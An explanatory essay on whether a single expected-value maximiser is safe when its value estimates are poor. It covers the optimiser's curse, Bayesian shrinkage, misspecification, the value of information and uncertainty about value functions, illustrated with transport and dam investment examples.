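# Is a single expected-value maximiser safe when expected value is poorly known?

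## Expected value, value estimates and what "safe" means

Expected-value maximisation is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then chooses the option with the highest total. Governments use a version of the rule, cost-benefit analysis, to decide which roads, railways and dams to build. The rule requires values and probabilities, but in most large decisions people have only estimates of them. It is hard to say whether the rule is still safe when those estimates are poor and a single body makes all the choices, partly because "safe" can mean several things.

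In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) simulated a choice among the 461 road and rail projects that competed for a place in Sweden's transport investment plan for 2010–2021. The simulated authority could fund 100 projects and picked those with the highest benefit-cost ratios, the estimated benefits of a project divided by its estimated cost. Eliasson and Fosgerau treated the listed benefits and costs as the true values and added random errors to produce forecasts that were right on average. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 per cent, the chosen projects cost about 15 per cent more than forecast, and the forecasts overstated their benefits by about as much. With a standard deviation of 50 per cent, both figures rose to around 30 per cent. Yet the chosen projects were still much better than the average proposal and included a large share of the real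 top 100.

A finance minister who had budgeted on those forecasts could reasonably call the procedure unsafe, while a taxpayer who compared it with choosing projects at random could reasonably disagree.

The authority here is a single optimiser: one decision-maker, whether a person, an institution or a machine, whose choice settles the matter for everyone affected. (Where any one of several agents can go ahead alone, there is a separate problem, the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of them acts.)

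### From expected value to value estimate

For an option $A$ with possible outcomes $o$, the expected value is

$$EV(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,V(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the decision-maker takes $A$, and $V$ is the value function, the rule that gives each outcome a number. The number might stand for money, lives or hours of travel time. When it measures how far someone prefers an outcome, or ought to prefer it, philosophers and economists call it a utility and the sum an expected utility.

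The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Getting wet is worth 0, staying dry with free hands 10, and staying dry while carrying an umbrella 5. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, while taking it is worth 5 whatever the weather, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 2, 8 and 4, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it is worth 4, so the walker should leave it. A value function that puts outcomes in the right order can therefore still give the wrong answer, because the gaps between the values also have to be right, and those are much harder to know.

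The gaps also explain why utility is not proportional to money. In an example Daniel Bernoulli gave in 1738, a lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, so it pays 10,000 on average. Bernoulli thought a rich man would be sensible to buy it and a pauper would not, because each further ducat matters less to someone who already has many. The value function can therefore account for caution about gambling without changing the rule of maximising expected value.

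So far we have assumed that the numbers are correct. Smith and Winkler dropped that assumption in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), and most later discussion uses their terms. They define an option's true value as the expected value an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power, and its value estimate as the number the analyst actually produces (reprinted in Ben-Haim, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, 2019). In their example, a consulting study costs $50,000, while working out the true value might cost millions. The optimiser never has access to the true value, so it acts on the estimate.

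The true value is still an average over possible outcomes, so what actually happens can differ from it. In the first version of the example, leaving the umbrella at home has a true value of 4, but the walker will get either 0 or 10. A bad outcome therefore doesn't prove that the estimate was bad, and it usually takes many decisions to distinguish bad luck from bad estimates. Smith and Winkler acknowledge a philosophical quibble about the word "true", since the number depends on what the decision-maker believes and wants and so isn't a fact about the world in the way a bridge's height is. They keep the word anyway, and for the arguments it is enough that a complete analysis would give some answer and that the actual analysis may give another.

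Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, observe that economists often fit a model to data and then work out the best decision as if the fitted numbers were exact. They argue that this leads to disappointment after the decision because it ignores uncertainty about the model.

### Five things that can be unknown

The authority can be ignorant of different things. In the mildest case, it knows the probabilities but not the outcome, as with a fair coin or a river with a very long flood record. Decision theorists call this risk, and the formula above handles it easily.

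Often the probabilities are unknown as well. Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, compare someone who has tossed a coin 1,000 times and found it fair with someone who holds a coin of unknown bias. The first can confidently put the chance of heads at one half, while the second may reasonably say that any probability is still open. This second situation is called ambiguity, and a 1961 thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg shows why it is a problem for expected value. An urn holds 90 balls, 30 red and the other 60 black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single probability fits both preferences, because the first makes sense only if the chance of black is below one third and the second only if it is above one third. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming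 Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, defends this pattern as reasonable when the stakes are high enough, though a strict Bayesian would call it a mistake.

Anyone facing the urn at least knows that the truth is one of 61 possible mixtures, whereas a traffic authority's model may not include the truth at all. If the model has no variable for people working from home, every setting of its parameters is wrong, and the authority is uncertain about the model itself. Formenti, following a classification by Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci, distinguishes the two cases by what further evidence could do. Under ambiguity, the decision-maker trusts that enough evidence of the right sort would lead her to settle on one of the candidates she already has. She does not count on that when her model may be misspecified. The distinction is blurry in practice. *Distributionally robust portfolio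 maximisation and marginal utility pricing* (2021) acknowledges that it can look artificial, and reserves "ambiguity" for cases where the candidates form a specific family, such as one formula with an unknown parameter.

The value function may be uncertain even when all the facts are known. An authority could know exactly how many minutes a motorway will save and how many hectares of forest it will destroy, yet have no idea how many minutes a hectare is worth. Bradley and Drechsler call this ethical uncertainty.

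Lastly, the authority may have all the facts and values it needs but be unable to complete the calculation. Transport projects affect each other's value. For example, a bypass is worth less if a railway opens beside it. To be sure of finding the best package, the Swedish authority would have to compare every possible set of 100 projects out of 461, and there are more than 10<sup>100</sup> of these. It will use a shortcut instead, and the answer will differ from the true one by an unknown amount. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) classifies this computational uncertainty under errors of modelling and analysis, separately from uncertainty about the outside world.

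Bradley and Drechsler argue that a decision-maker can often partly fold all five into one large probability distribution, for example by treating the worth of a hectare as another unknown quantity and averaging over it. But they argue that this changes the form of the uncertainty and makes it more severe, because she then needs probabilities for things on which she has even less evidence. An authority that can estimate next year's traffic may have no basis for judging how probable it is that a hectare of old forest outweighs a million commuter minutes.

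### Estimation error and misspecification

Estimation error is the gap between a value estimate and the true value, whatever caused it. Part of the gap may be noise. A passenger count on one rainy Tuesday gives a poor estimate of yearly traffic, and counts on 200 more days give a better one. Another cause is misspecification, an error in the form of the model or value function, such as a missing factor. If a forecast of next year's traffic ignores a competing bus line that opens that year, counting passengers for another 200 days this year makes the forecast more precise but doesn't correct the error.

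*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compared estimates with results for 2,062 public investments in 104 countries, from 1927 to 2013. On average, rail projects cost 40 per cent more than estimated and carried 34 per cent fewer passengers than forecast. Dams overran their cost estimates by 85 per cent. Flyvbjerg and Bester found no improvement over time, and they stress that the errors lean in one direction. Such a bias adds up over many projects, whereas random errors tend to cancel out.

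That is strong evidence that value estimates for public works can be badly off, but weaker evidence about why. The data cover projects that somebody decided to build, often because the estimates looked good. In Eliasson and Fosgerau's simulation, this kind of selection produced sizeable overruns even though the forecasts were unbiased, and Flyvbjerg and Bester concede that it may have affected their sample. They also measure benefits narrowly, usually by first-year traffic, and have figures for both costs and benefits for only 327 of the projects. So we can't tell from these data how much of the gap comes from each of misspecification, biased forecasting and picking the best-looking proposals.

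### Two meanings of "riskier"

When people call one project riskier than another, they may mean that its outcomes are more spread out, or that the estimate of its value is less reliable. Bernoulli's ticket has outcomes as far apart as 0 and 20,000 ducats, but its average is known exactly. For a tunnel through rock that nobody has drilled, a complete analysis might put the cost within a narrow band, because the rock is already hard or soft, but today's estimate could be off by half. Test bores would improve that estimate, whereas the ticket-holder can't learn any more about the draw by studying it.

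An optimiser that counts plain money and takes its estimates at face value ignores both the spread of outcomes and the reliability of those estimates. It is indifferent between the ticket and 10,000 ducats for certain, and it treats a guess about the tunnel like a measured quantity. A value function that makes each further ducat count for less steers the optimiser away from widely spread outcomes, but it does not correct a wrong estimate.

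### Three meanings of "safe"

Here $A^*$ is the option the optimiser chooses, $\hat{\mu}$ is a value estimate, $\mu$ is a true value and $X$ is the value that actually results. A choice can be safe in three ways.

- It is safe against disappointment if, on average over many such decisions, the result does not fall short of the forecast: $E[X_{A^*} - \hat{\mu}_{A^*}] \geq 0$.
- It is safe against a bad choice if $\mu_{A^*}$ is not far below the true value of the best available option or, as a more lenient standard, of doing nothing.
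- It is safe against catastrophe if the chance of an outcome below some disastrous level $c$ stays under a limit $\delta$: $P(X_{A^*} < c) \leq \delta$.

The finance minister in the Swedish case cares about disappointment. Flyvbjerg and Bester's warning about projects that nobody should have started concerns the lenient standard for a bad choice. They estimate that benefit-cost ratios are typically overstated by 50 to 200 per cent. On those figures, a project with an estimated ratio of 1.5 returns between 0.5 and 1.0 for each unit of cost, which is at best no better than doing nothing.

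A decision-maker can be disappointed by a choice that was not a mistake. Suppose an authority compares three projects, each with a true value of exactly zero, the same as doing nothing. Its estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of one unit. If it picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high by 0.85 units on average, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. The authority will be disappointed, but it cannot have chosen badly, because all three projects are equally good. If the true values are instead −1, 0 and 1, it picks the best project 73 per cent of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaced a faulty simulation that had put the disappointment in the second case at only 0.22.

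An expected-value maximiser can have every figure right and still exceed a limit on the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the authority must protect a valley from floods. A dam has a 99 per cent chance of bringing 200 units of benefit and a 1 per cent chance of a collapse that does 5,000 units of harm, so its true value is 198 − 50 = 148. An embankment brings 100 units for certain. If the authority knows all this and maximises expected value, it builds the dam. The dam is safe against disappointment, because results will match the forecast on average, and safe against a bad choice, because no other option has a higher true value. But if the limit on catastrophe is one chance in a thousand, the dam's risk of collapse is ten times too high. Building the embankment instead would keep the authority within the limit but give up 48 units of true value.

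A defender of expected value will object that the limit is unnecessary. If 5,000 units is the right figure for how bad a collapse would be, the dam is worth the risk. If people recoil from the dam, 5,000 may be too low. At any figure above 9,800, the embankment has the higher expected value, so an expected-value maximiser would choose it without a separate limit. But the authority may have no good way of telling whether the right figure is 5,000 or 10,000, and its choice depends on the answer.

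## Does maximising expected value already allow for uncertainty?

An authority that can't tell whether a dam collapse would do 5,000 or 10,000 units of harm can still calculate the dam's expected value. Bayesian decision theory treats every kind of uncertainty as a matter of degrees of belief, so the authority gives each figure a probability and takes the weighted average. At even odds the average harm is 7,500, so the dam scores 198 − 75 = 123, against the embankment's 100. The embankment would score higher only if the authority were more than 96 per cent sure of the higher figure. A Bayesian sees no need for an extra penalty for ignorance, because the average already includes the doubt about the harm and a safety margin would count it twice.

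### The Bayesian argument

The argument needs four premises:

1. The decision-maker can put all her uncertainty about an option's value into one probability distribution, whether the doubt concerns the weather, the right model or the worth of a hectare of forest.
2. That distribution fits the evidence.
3. She conditions on everything she knows (she replaces each probability with the probability given all her evidence), including how the option came to be selected.
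4. The best act is the one with the highest mean under the resulting distribution.

If all four hold, her value estimate is no longer a raw forecast that someone might need to correct. Write $D$ for everything she knows. Her estimate for option $A$ is $\hat{\mu}_A = E[\mu_A \mid D]$, the expected true value given $D$. Her choice $A^*$ depends only on $D$, so the equation holds for whichever option she picks, and

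$$E[\mu_{A^*} - \hat{\mu}_{A^*}] = 0$$

however many options she searched. By her own probabilities, then, she is safe against disappointment. She is also as safe against a bad choice as her information allows, since every option she rejected had an equal or lower mean. She has no guarantee against catastrophe, as the dam example showed.

A lot depends on whether the maximiser accounts for how its estimates were selected. Suppose a consultant counts traffic on ten days and reports only the busiest. The number is accurate, and an authority that knows how he picked it will treat it as the highest of ten counts, but one that doesn't will plan too wide a road. Conditioning also pulls noisy, extreme estimates towards what is normal for similar projects, which statisticians call shrinkage.

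### What the representation theorems prove

*Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* describes the representation theorems as the most compelling arguments for ranking options by an average. These theorems derive the averaging from conditions on a person's preferences.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known version in 1944. It concerns lotteries whose probabilities are known, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out its conditions:

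- Completeness: the person can rank any two lotteries, ties allowed.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, replacing A with B inside a larger lottery never makes that lottery worse.

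Her preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a value function for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value. Her preferences also determine this function, except for its zero point and unit. Suppose she prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's value is then three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Scores of 0, 0.75 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff describe her preferences, and so do 1, 4 and 5.

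A fixed limit on the risk of catastrophe can violate Independence. An authority that refuses any option with more than one chance in a thousand of a collapse, and otherwise maximises expected value, prefers the embankment to the dam. But it would also prefer a draw with a 5 per cent chance of the dam and a 95 per cent chance of the embankment to the embankment itself, because the draw's risk of collapse is one in 2,000, which is within the limit, and its expected value is higher, at 102.4. This violates Independence, which implies that adding a small chance of a worse option can't be an improvement. The limit also causes a practical problem. If the draw selects the dam, the risk of collapse rises to one in 100, and the authority's own rule forbids building it.

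Supporters of a fixed limit can reply that Independence is too strong. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people take a sure $2,400 over a lottery in which 33 tickets out of 100 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If the 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch, and prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No value function over money alone fits both choices. Some defenders of expected value reply that winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is a worse outcome than simply winning nothing. Redescribing the outcomes this way makes the choices consistent, but enough redescription would make any pattern of choice consistent, and the theory could then no longer be used to show that anyone's choices are irrational.

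In 1954 Leonard Savage addressed the more common situation, in which nobody supplies the probabilities, by deriving them from preferences too. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage proved that if a person's preferences over a rich enough set of acts satisfy his axioms, they can be represented as maximising expected value, using a value function and exactly one probability function. His main axiom requires her, when comparing two acts, to ignore any state of the world in which they have the same result. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) shows that this axiom is equivalent to a dominance condition, in the spirit of "if it's better whichever way things turn out, it's better", so anyone who rejects the axiom must also reject that condition.

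The theorems support the premises about a single distribution and about choosing the highest mean, but not the premise that the distribution fits the evidence. Suppose two authorities are considering the same tunnel, and one puts the chance of soft rock at 90 per cent and the other at 10 per cent. Both can satisfy every one of Savage's axioms, although at least one of them is badly wrong about the rock. An authority that is certain no dam ever fails can satisfy them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the theory as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside whether a person's beliefs are reasonable.

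Philosophers also dispute whether the probabilities in the theorem are the person's beliefs. The same preferences fit other descriptions, in which she has incoherent degrees of belief and follows some other rule. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorems therefore can't serve as the foundation of decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* gives the usual answer, that expected value is still the best explanation of such preferences. Savage's "rich enough" set also includes acts that bring total bliss to everyone even in states where a meteor has wiped out humanity, and it isn't clear what it would mean to prefer one of those.

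### A project with an unknown chance of success

Suppose a project pays +10 if it succeeds and −8 if it fails. If its chance of success is $p$, its expected value is $10p - 8(1-p) = 18p - 8$. At a known chance of 0.5 that comes to 1. Now suppose the authority doesn't know the chance. It could be 0.2 or 0.8, and the authority finds the two equally credible. At 0.2 the project is worth −4.4 and at 0.8 it is worth 6.4, and the average of those is again 1. The formula is a straight line in $p$, so averaging over the possible values of $p$ gives the same answer as putting in the average $p$. For one choice, made now, the uncertainty about the probability drops out. (People who would still pay to have the known 0.5 are showing the aversion to ambiguity that Ellsberg's urn brings out.)

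The two projects stop being equivalent as soon as the authority can learn something before it acts.

| What the authority can do | Chance known to be 0.5 | Chance 0.2 or 0.8, equally credible |
|---|---|---|
| Decide now | 1 | 1 |
| Run one free pilot, then decide | 1 | 2.12 |
| Find out the chance, then decide | 1 | 3.2 |

If the authority can find out the chance for free, it builds if the chance is 0.8 but not if it is 0.2, so its expected value is ½ × 6.4 + ½ × 0 = 3.2. A pilot that succeeds with the same chance as the real project is less informative, but still useful. If the pilot succeeds, the chance for the real project rises to 0.68 and the authority builds, but if it fails, the chance falls to 0.32 and the authority doesn't. If the authority already knew that the chance was 0.5, it would learn nothing from a pilot.

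This illustrates a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a racehorse should prefer a probability based on all the available facts to one based only on the jockey, if each is correct relative to the facts it uses. Good answered that using free evidence never lowers expected value and often raises it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the proof and traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

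Let $f(j,k)$ be the contribution that act $j$ makes to expected value in the cases where the evidence turns out to be $k$. Someone who looks first can choose the best act for each $k$, while someone who doesn't must choose one act for all of them. The theorem follows from the inequality

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\geq\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

For the project, building contributes 3.2 if the chance is 0.8 and −2.2 if it is 0.2, and not building contributes 0 either way. The left side is 3.2 + 0 = 3.2 and the right side is 3.2 − 2.2 = 1. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares the left side to a country that lets each state have the tax system that suits it best, and the right side to a country that imposes one system everywhere.

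The two sides are equal when the same act would be best whatever the evidence showed. An adviser who identifies the right chance only 55 per cent of the time is worthless, because even after his most pessimistic report the project is worth 0.46 and the authority still builds. Good also treated looking through one's own files as an observation, so the theorem supports the premise that a decision-maker should condition on everything she already knows.

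The theorem assumes that the evidence is free, that gathering it doesn't change the thing it is about, and that the decision-maker expects to update by conditioning. Ahmed and Salow argue that these conditions aren't enough. Their example is an unmarked clock whose hand can point in 60 directions. When it points to 53, a glance tells the viewer only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even, pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on "even", and loses. The same happens at every position, with odd and even swapped where needed, so she would do better not to look. She loses because she can't tell exactly which evidence the glance has given her. The example is contrived, and it is controversial whether perception works this way, but it shows that the guarantee depends on her knowing how her evidence comes about. Bradley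 and Steele find in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the guarantee also fails for people whose probabilities are ranges.

Uncertainty about a probability matters again when the authority builds many projects. If it builds 100 that all have the same unknown chance, the expected total is 100, the same as with a known chance of 0.5. But the average result per project will probably be close to 1 with the known chance, and almost always close to 6.4 or −4.4 with the unknown one. This undermines a popular argument for expected value, that results average out over many decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on expected utility points out that the argument needs the trials to be independent, and these projects are not, because they share one unknown chance. If losing 440 would bankrupt the authority, it has to value the programme as a whole, because valuing the projects one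 at a time would miss the danger.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

Suppose the authority has to pour the concrete before it learns the chance of success. If it can't undo the work, the information comes too late to help with this decision, and the project is worth 1 again. Acting too early lowers the project's value from 3.2 to 1, a loss of 2.2 units.

Between these extremes, suppose the authority can start now, learn the chance and then cancel at a cost of $c$. The plan is worth $3.2 - c/2$ as long as $c$ is below 4.4. If cancelling is free, it makes no difference whether the authority starts before or after learning the chance. If cancelling costs 4.4, it is as bad as carrying on, so the plan's value falls back to 1.

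A Bayesian doesn't regard any of this as a flaw in expected-value maximisation. "Wait and find out" is an option like any other, and an optimiser that has it on its list will pick it whenever waiting costs less than 2.2. But an authority whose list contains only "build" and "don't build" will build, and nothing in its calculation will reveal the missing 2.2 units. (The off-switch game, a model of a machine that is unsure of its goal and may let a person switch it off, applies the same reasoning about information.)

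### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The authority gave even odds to chances of 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose that only one in five projects of this kind has the 0.8 chance. An authority that builds them all expects to gain 1 per project but loses 2.24 on average. Information helps here, even though the prior is wrong. If the authority learns each project's chance before deciding whether to build it, it gains 1.28 per project on average, well short of the 3.2 it expected.

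This remedy works because one of the two hypotheses was true. Statisticians call this condition realisability, meaning that the prior gives some probability to the process that actually produces the evidence. Suppose instead that the true chance is 0.5 and the authority still considers only 0.2 and 0.8. Its value estimate of 1 is correct before any evidence arrives, but more data of the same kind then makes the estimate worse. Each success multiplies its odds on 0.8 by four and each failure divides them by four, so its opinion never settles. After 100 trials there is a 76 per cent chance that it is more than 99 per cent sure of one of two false hypotheses, and it will turn down a project worth 1 nearly half the time.

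*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. It says that losing realisability may lead to endless swings of this kind, probabilities that don't match frequencies, and estimates of an average that are arbitrarily far off.

A Bayesian will reply that the authority should consider more than two values. If it spreads its prior over every probability from 0 to 1, the evidence will lead it to 0.5. That is the right answer for a coin or a series of identical projects, but a transport system is neither, and no one can write down every way it might work. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, takes the Bayesian approach to its limit by giving some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, but no computer can do the calculation this requires.

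A more modest reply doesn't assume realisability. Suppose we score predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Then a Bayesian's total score can fall below that of any hypothesis $h$ on her list by at most $\log(1/\pi(h))$, where $\pi(h)$ is the prior probability of $h$. For the authority with two hypotheses, that is one bit, however long it keeps predicting. The finance minister could fairly find this less reassuring than it sounds, because the guarantee is only relative to 0.2 and 0.8, which are both poor predictors. Demski and Garrabrant also stress that the guarantee covers only predictions. The existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realisability.

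Sometimes the true possibility is left out because nobody thought of it. A dam authority may list floods, earthquakes and bad concrete but never consider that a quarry will open next door. Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, points out that Savage himself restricted his theory to "small worlds", in which it is always feasible to consider every possibility before acting. In a large world, some possibilities can't be considered until they arise.

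The Bayesian can add an entry for "something else" and estimate its probability from experience. If one dam in 50 has failed for a reason that wasn't on its designers' list, 2 per cent is a sensible starting figure. This is much better than omitting the entry, which amounts to setting its probability at zero. It works less well when one of the options being compared is new, because that option has no record of surprises. The authority will also have trouble updating on evidence, because it needs to know how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and it has no such figure for "something else".

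### Calculations nobody can finish

Even if the authority has the right hypotheses, it may be unable to work out what they imply. Bayesian theory assumes that a decision-maker knows every logical consequence of her beliefs. Under that assumption, the Swedish transport planners already know which set of 100 projects is best and need no shortcut.

A second encyclopedia article called *Decision Theory* describes expected value as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, rather than as a procedure to follow. On this view, a planner who uses a rule of thumb does well if her choices come close to those the full calculation would favour. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it considerably weakens the case for safety. The Bayesian argument shows that an ideal calculation would be safe against disappointment, but the authority acts on a shortcut, so somebody has to check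 separately how far the shortcut's choices differ from the ideal ones.

Another defence is to treat the unfinished calculation as one more unknown. The planners could evaluate a few thousand random sets of projects and use the results to judge how much a longer search would gain. This works well enough for a practical question like theirs, but it has a problem as a general theory. Demski and Garrabrant explain that no computable set of probabilities can reflect all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. An agent that starts with a prior over mathematics and updates on whatever it proves can end up swinging back and forth, like the authority with the two false hypotheses.

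### Value functions without a common scale

The remaining difficulty is uncertainty about values. Suppose an authority is unsure which of two value functions is right, one based on travel time and the other on forests. A motorway scores +10 on the travel function and −8 on the forest function, and leaving the land alone scores 0 on both. If the authority gives the two functions equal probability, the motorway averages +1, so the authority builds it. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves a value function's zero point and unit arbitrary, so every number in the forest function can be doubled without changing its rankings or its trade-offs between risks. The motorway then scores −16 on the forest function and averages −3, so the authority doesn't build it.

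The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same obstacle to comparing two people's gains. Both may rank the three holidays identically and accept the same lotteries, even though one would love Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. We therefore can't tell from their preferences whose gain is bigger. The same algebra applies when the two value functions are rival views held by one person.

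A Bayesian can answer that one person, unlike two people, has a single set of preferences. The authority can ask itself whether it would rather risk losing the motorway if travel time is what matters, or losing the forest if forests are what matter. If its answers satisfy the axioms, they fix the exchange rate between the two functions. This solution is consistent, and perhaps the only one that stays within the theory. But the authority has then chosen the exchange rate itself, and it cannot learn from traffic counts or forest surveys that it chose wrongly.

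The authority could instead adopt a convention, such as rescaling each function so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. With only two options, the motorway scores 1 for travel and 0 for forests, leaving the land alone scores the reverse, and they tie. Adding a third option can break the tie, even if the authority would never choose it. For example, a plan to fell the whole forest might be as good for travel as the motorway but score −80 on the forest function. The motorway's −8 is then a small part of the range, so its rescaled forest score rises from 0 to 0.9 and it wins easily.

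The problem is milder when the rival functions assign the same value to something. In the dam example, both assigned the embankment 100 units and differed only on the harm of a collapse, so the benefit of flood protection could serve as a shared unit. Planners who agree on the value of an hour's travel can use that hour in the same way, even if they disagree about the value of forests.

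## Why the option with the highest estimate is usually overestimated

Planners who measure every project in hours of travel saved still have to forecast those hours. Even if their forecasts are right on average, the highest one will tend to be too high, an effect called the optimiser's curse. The top project usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its forecast was too high.

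Smith and Winkler named the optimiser's curse in 2006, but others had described it earlier. K. C. Brown discussed it in a 1974 note on company investment forecasts, and J. Richard Harrison and James March, who studied how organisations make decisions, wrote about "postdecision surprise" in 1984. The related and better-known winner's curse comes from a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell on bidding for oil rights. The company that wins the auction is often the one that most overestimated the oil. The winner's curse arises when many bidders judge the same thing, while the optimiser's curse affects a single decision-maker who judges many options. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) attributes slow checkout queues, and second dates that are duller than the first, to the optimiser's curse.

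### A short proof

Let $A^*$ be the option the optimiser chooses and $B$ the option that is truly best. The optimiser chose $A^*$ for its high estimate, so $\hat{\mu}_{A^*} \geq \hat{\mu}_B$. But no option has a higher true value than $B$, so $\mu_{A^*} \leq \mu_B$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\hat{\mu}_{A^*} - \mu_{A^*} \;\geq\; \hat{\mu}_B - \mu_B$$

The left side is the error in the winner's estimate and the right side is the error in $B$'s. The true values alone determine which option is $B$, so the right side averages zero. The left side therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if there is any chance that the optimiser picks something other than the best option. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) prove this in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* for true values and errors of any distribution.

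The size of the effect does depend on the distribution. If $n$ options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner's estimate is too high on average by

$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The integral is the average of the highest of $n$ random draws.

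| Equally good options | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 15 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

With ten such options, the winning estimate is too low only if all ten estimates are too low, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. Going from 10 options to 1,000 only about doubles the overestimate. It grows faster if the errors are heavy-tailed, because a longer list is then more likely to contain one very large error.

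The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ a lot. In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures for three options, a gap of two standard deviations between neighbouring true values reduces the average disappointment to 0.21, and the optimiser picks the best option 92 per cent of the time. With a gap of three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98 per cent.

Shared errors also weaken the selection effect. If every forecast relies on the same mistaken fuel price, the mistake may raise or lower them all together, but it doesn't change which project ranks highest. Suppose all three projects share three-quarters of the error variance. The part that differs between them then has half the standard deviation of the total error, so the selection effect for three equally good projects falls from 0.85 to 0.42.

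### The forecast changes but the ranking may not

The Bayesian remedy is to rank options by posterior mean instead of by raw estimate. Suppose the true values of projects of this kind follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, which serves as the prior, and the estimate $\hat{\mu}$ has noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The posterior mean is

$$m + b\,(\hat{\mu} - m), \qquad b = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

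The weight $b$ is close to 1 when the noise is small compared with the real differences between projects, and close to 0 when the noise is much larger.

If all the projects share one prior and are equally hard to forecast, they all have the same $b$. With a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, $b$ is one half, so estimates of 2, 1 and −0.5 shrink to 1, 0.5 and −0.25. The top project still ranks first, although its forecast halves. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) likewise stresses that a disappointed optimiser has not necessarily chosen badly.

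Even then, the correction matters when the optimiser compares the winner with an option whose value is well known. Suppose the authority could spend the same money on resurfacing existing roads, at a known value of 1.2. The top project, with an estimate of 2, looks much better. But shrinkage lowers that estimate to 1, so the authority should resurface the roads.

### When some estimates are noisier than others

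A known alternative is an option whose estimate has no noise, but the same reversal can happen between any two options when one estimate is noisier than the other. Suppose a well-studied project has an estimate of 1.0 and a speculative one 1.5, and the prior for both has mean 0 and variance 1.

| | Well-studied project | Speculative project |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimate | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.2 | 2 |
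| Weight on the estimate, $b$ | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| Posterior mean | 0.96 | 0.3 |

An optimiser picks the speculative project if it takes the estimates at face value, but the well-studied one if it shrinks them. After shrinking, the speculative project would rank first only if its original estimate were above 4.8. On these assumptions, it still has about a 24 per cent chance of being the better project, but that isn't enough to choose it.

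The mistake gets worse as the list gets longer. Suppose the authority has ten projects of each type. The highest estimate among the well-studied projects will average 1.57, and that project's true value will average 1.51. The highest estimate among the speculative projects will average 3.44, but that project's true value will average only 0.69. An authority that picks the highest estimate on the combined list will therefore usually pick a speculative project. On average, the project will fall short of its estimate, and the authority will do worse than if it had ignored the speculative projects.

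An expected-value maximiser should sometimes mark an uncertain option up, because shrinkage moves an estimate towards the prior mean, which may be higher than the estimate. If projects of this kind were worth 2 on average, the well-studied project would have a posterior mean of 1.04 and the speculative one 1.9. The authority should then choose the speculative project, because it would have good evidence that the well-studied one was below average and hardly any evidence about the speculative one.

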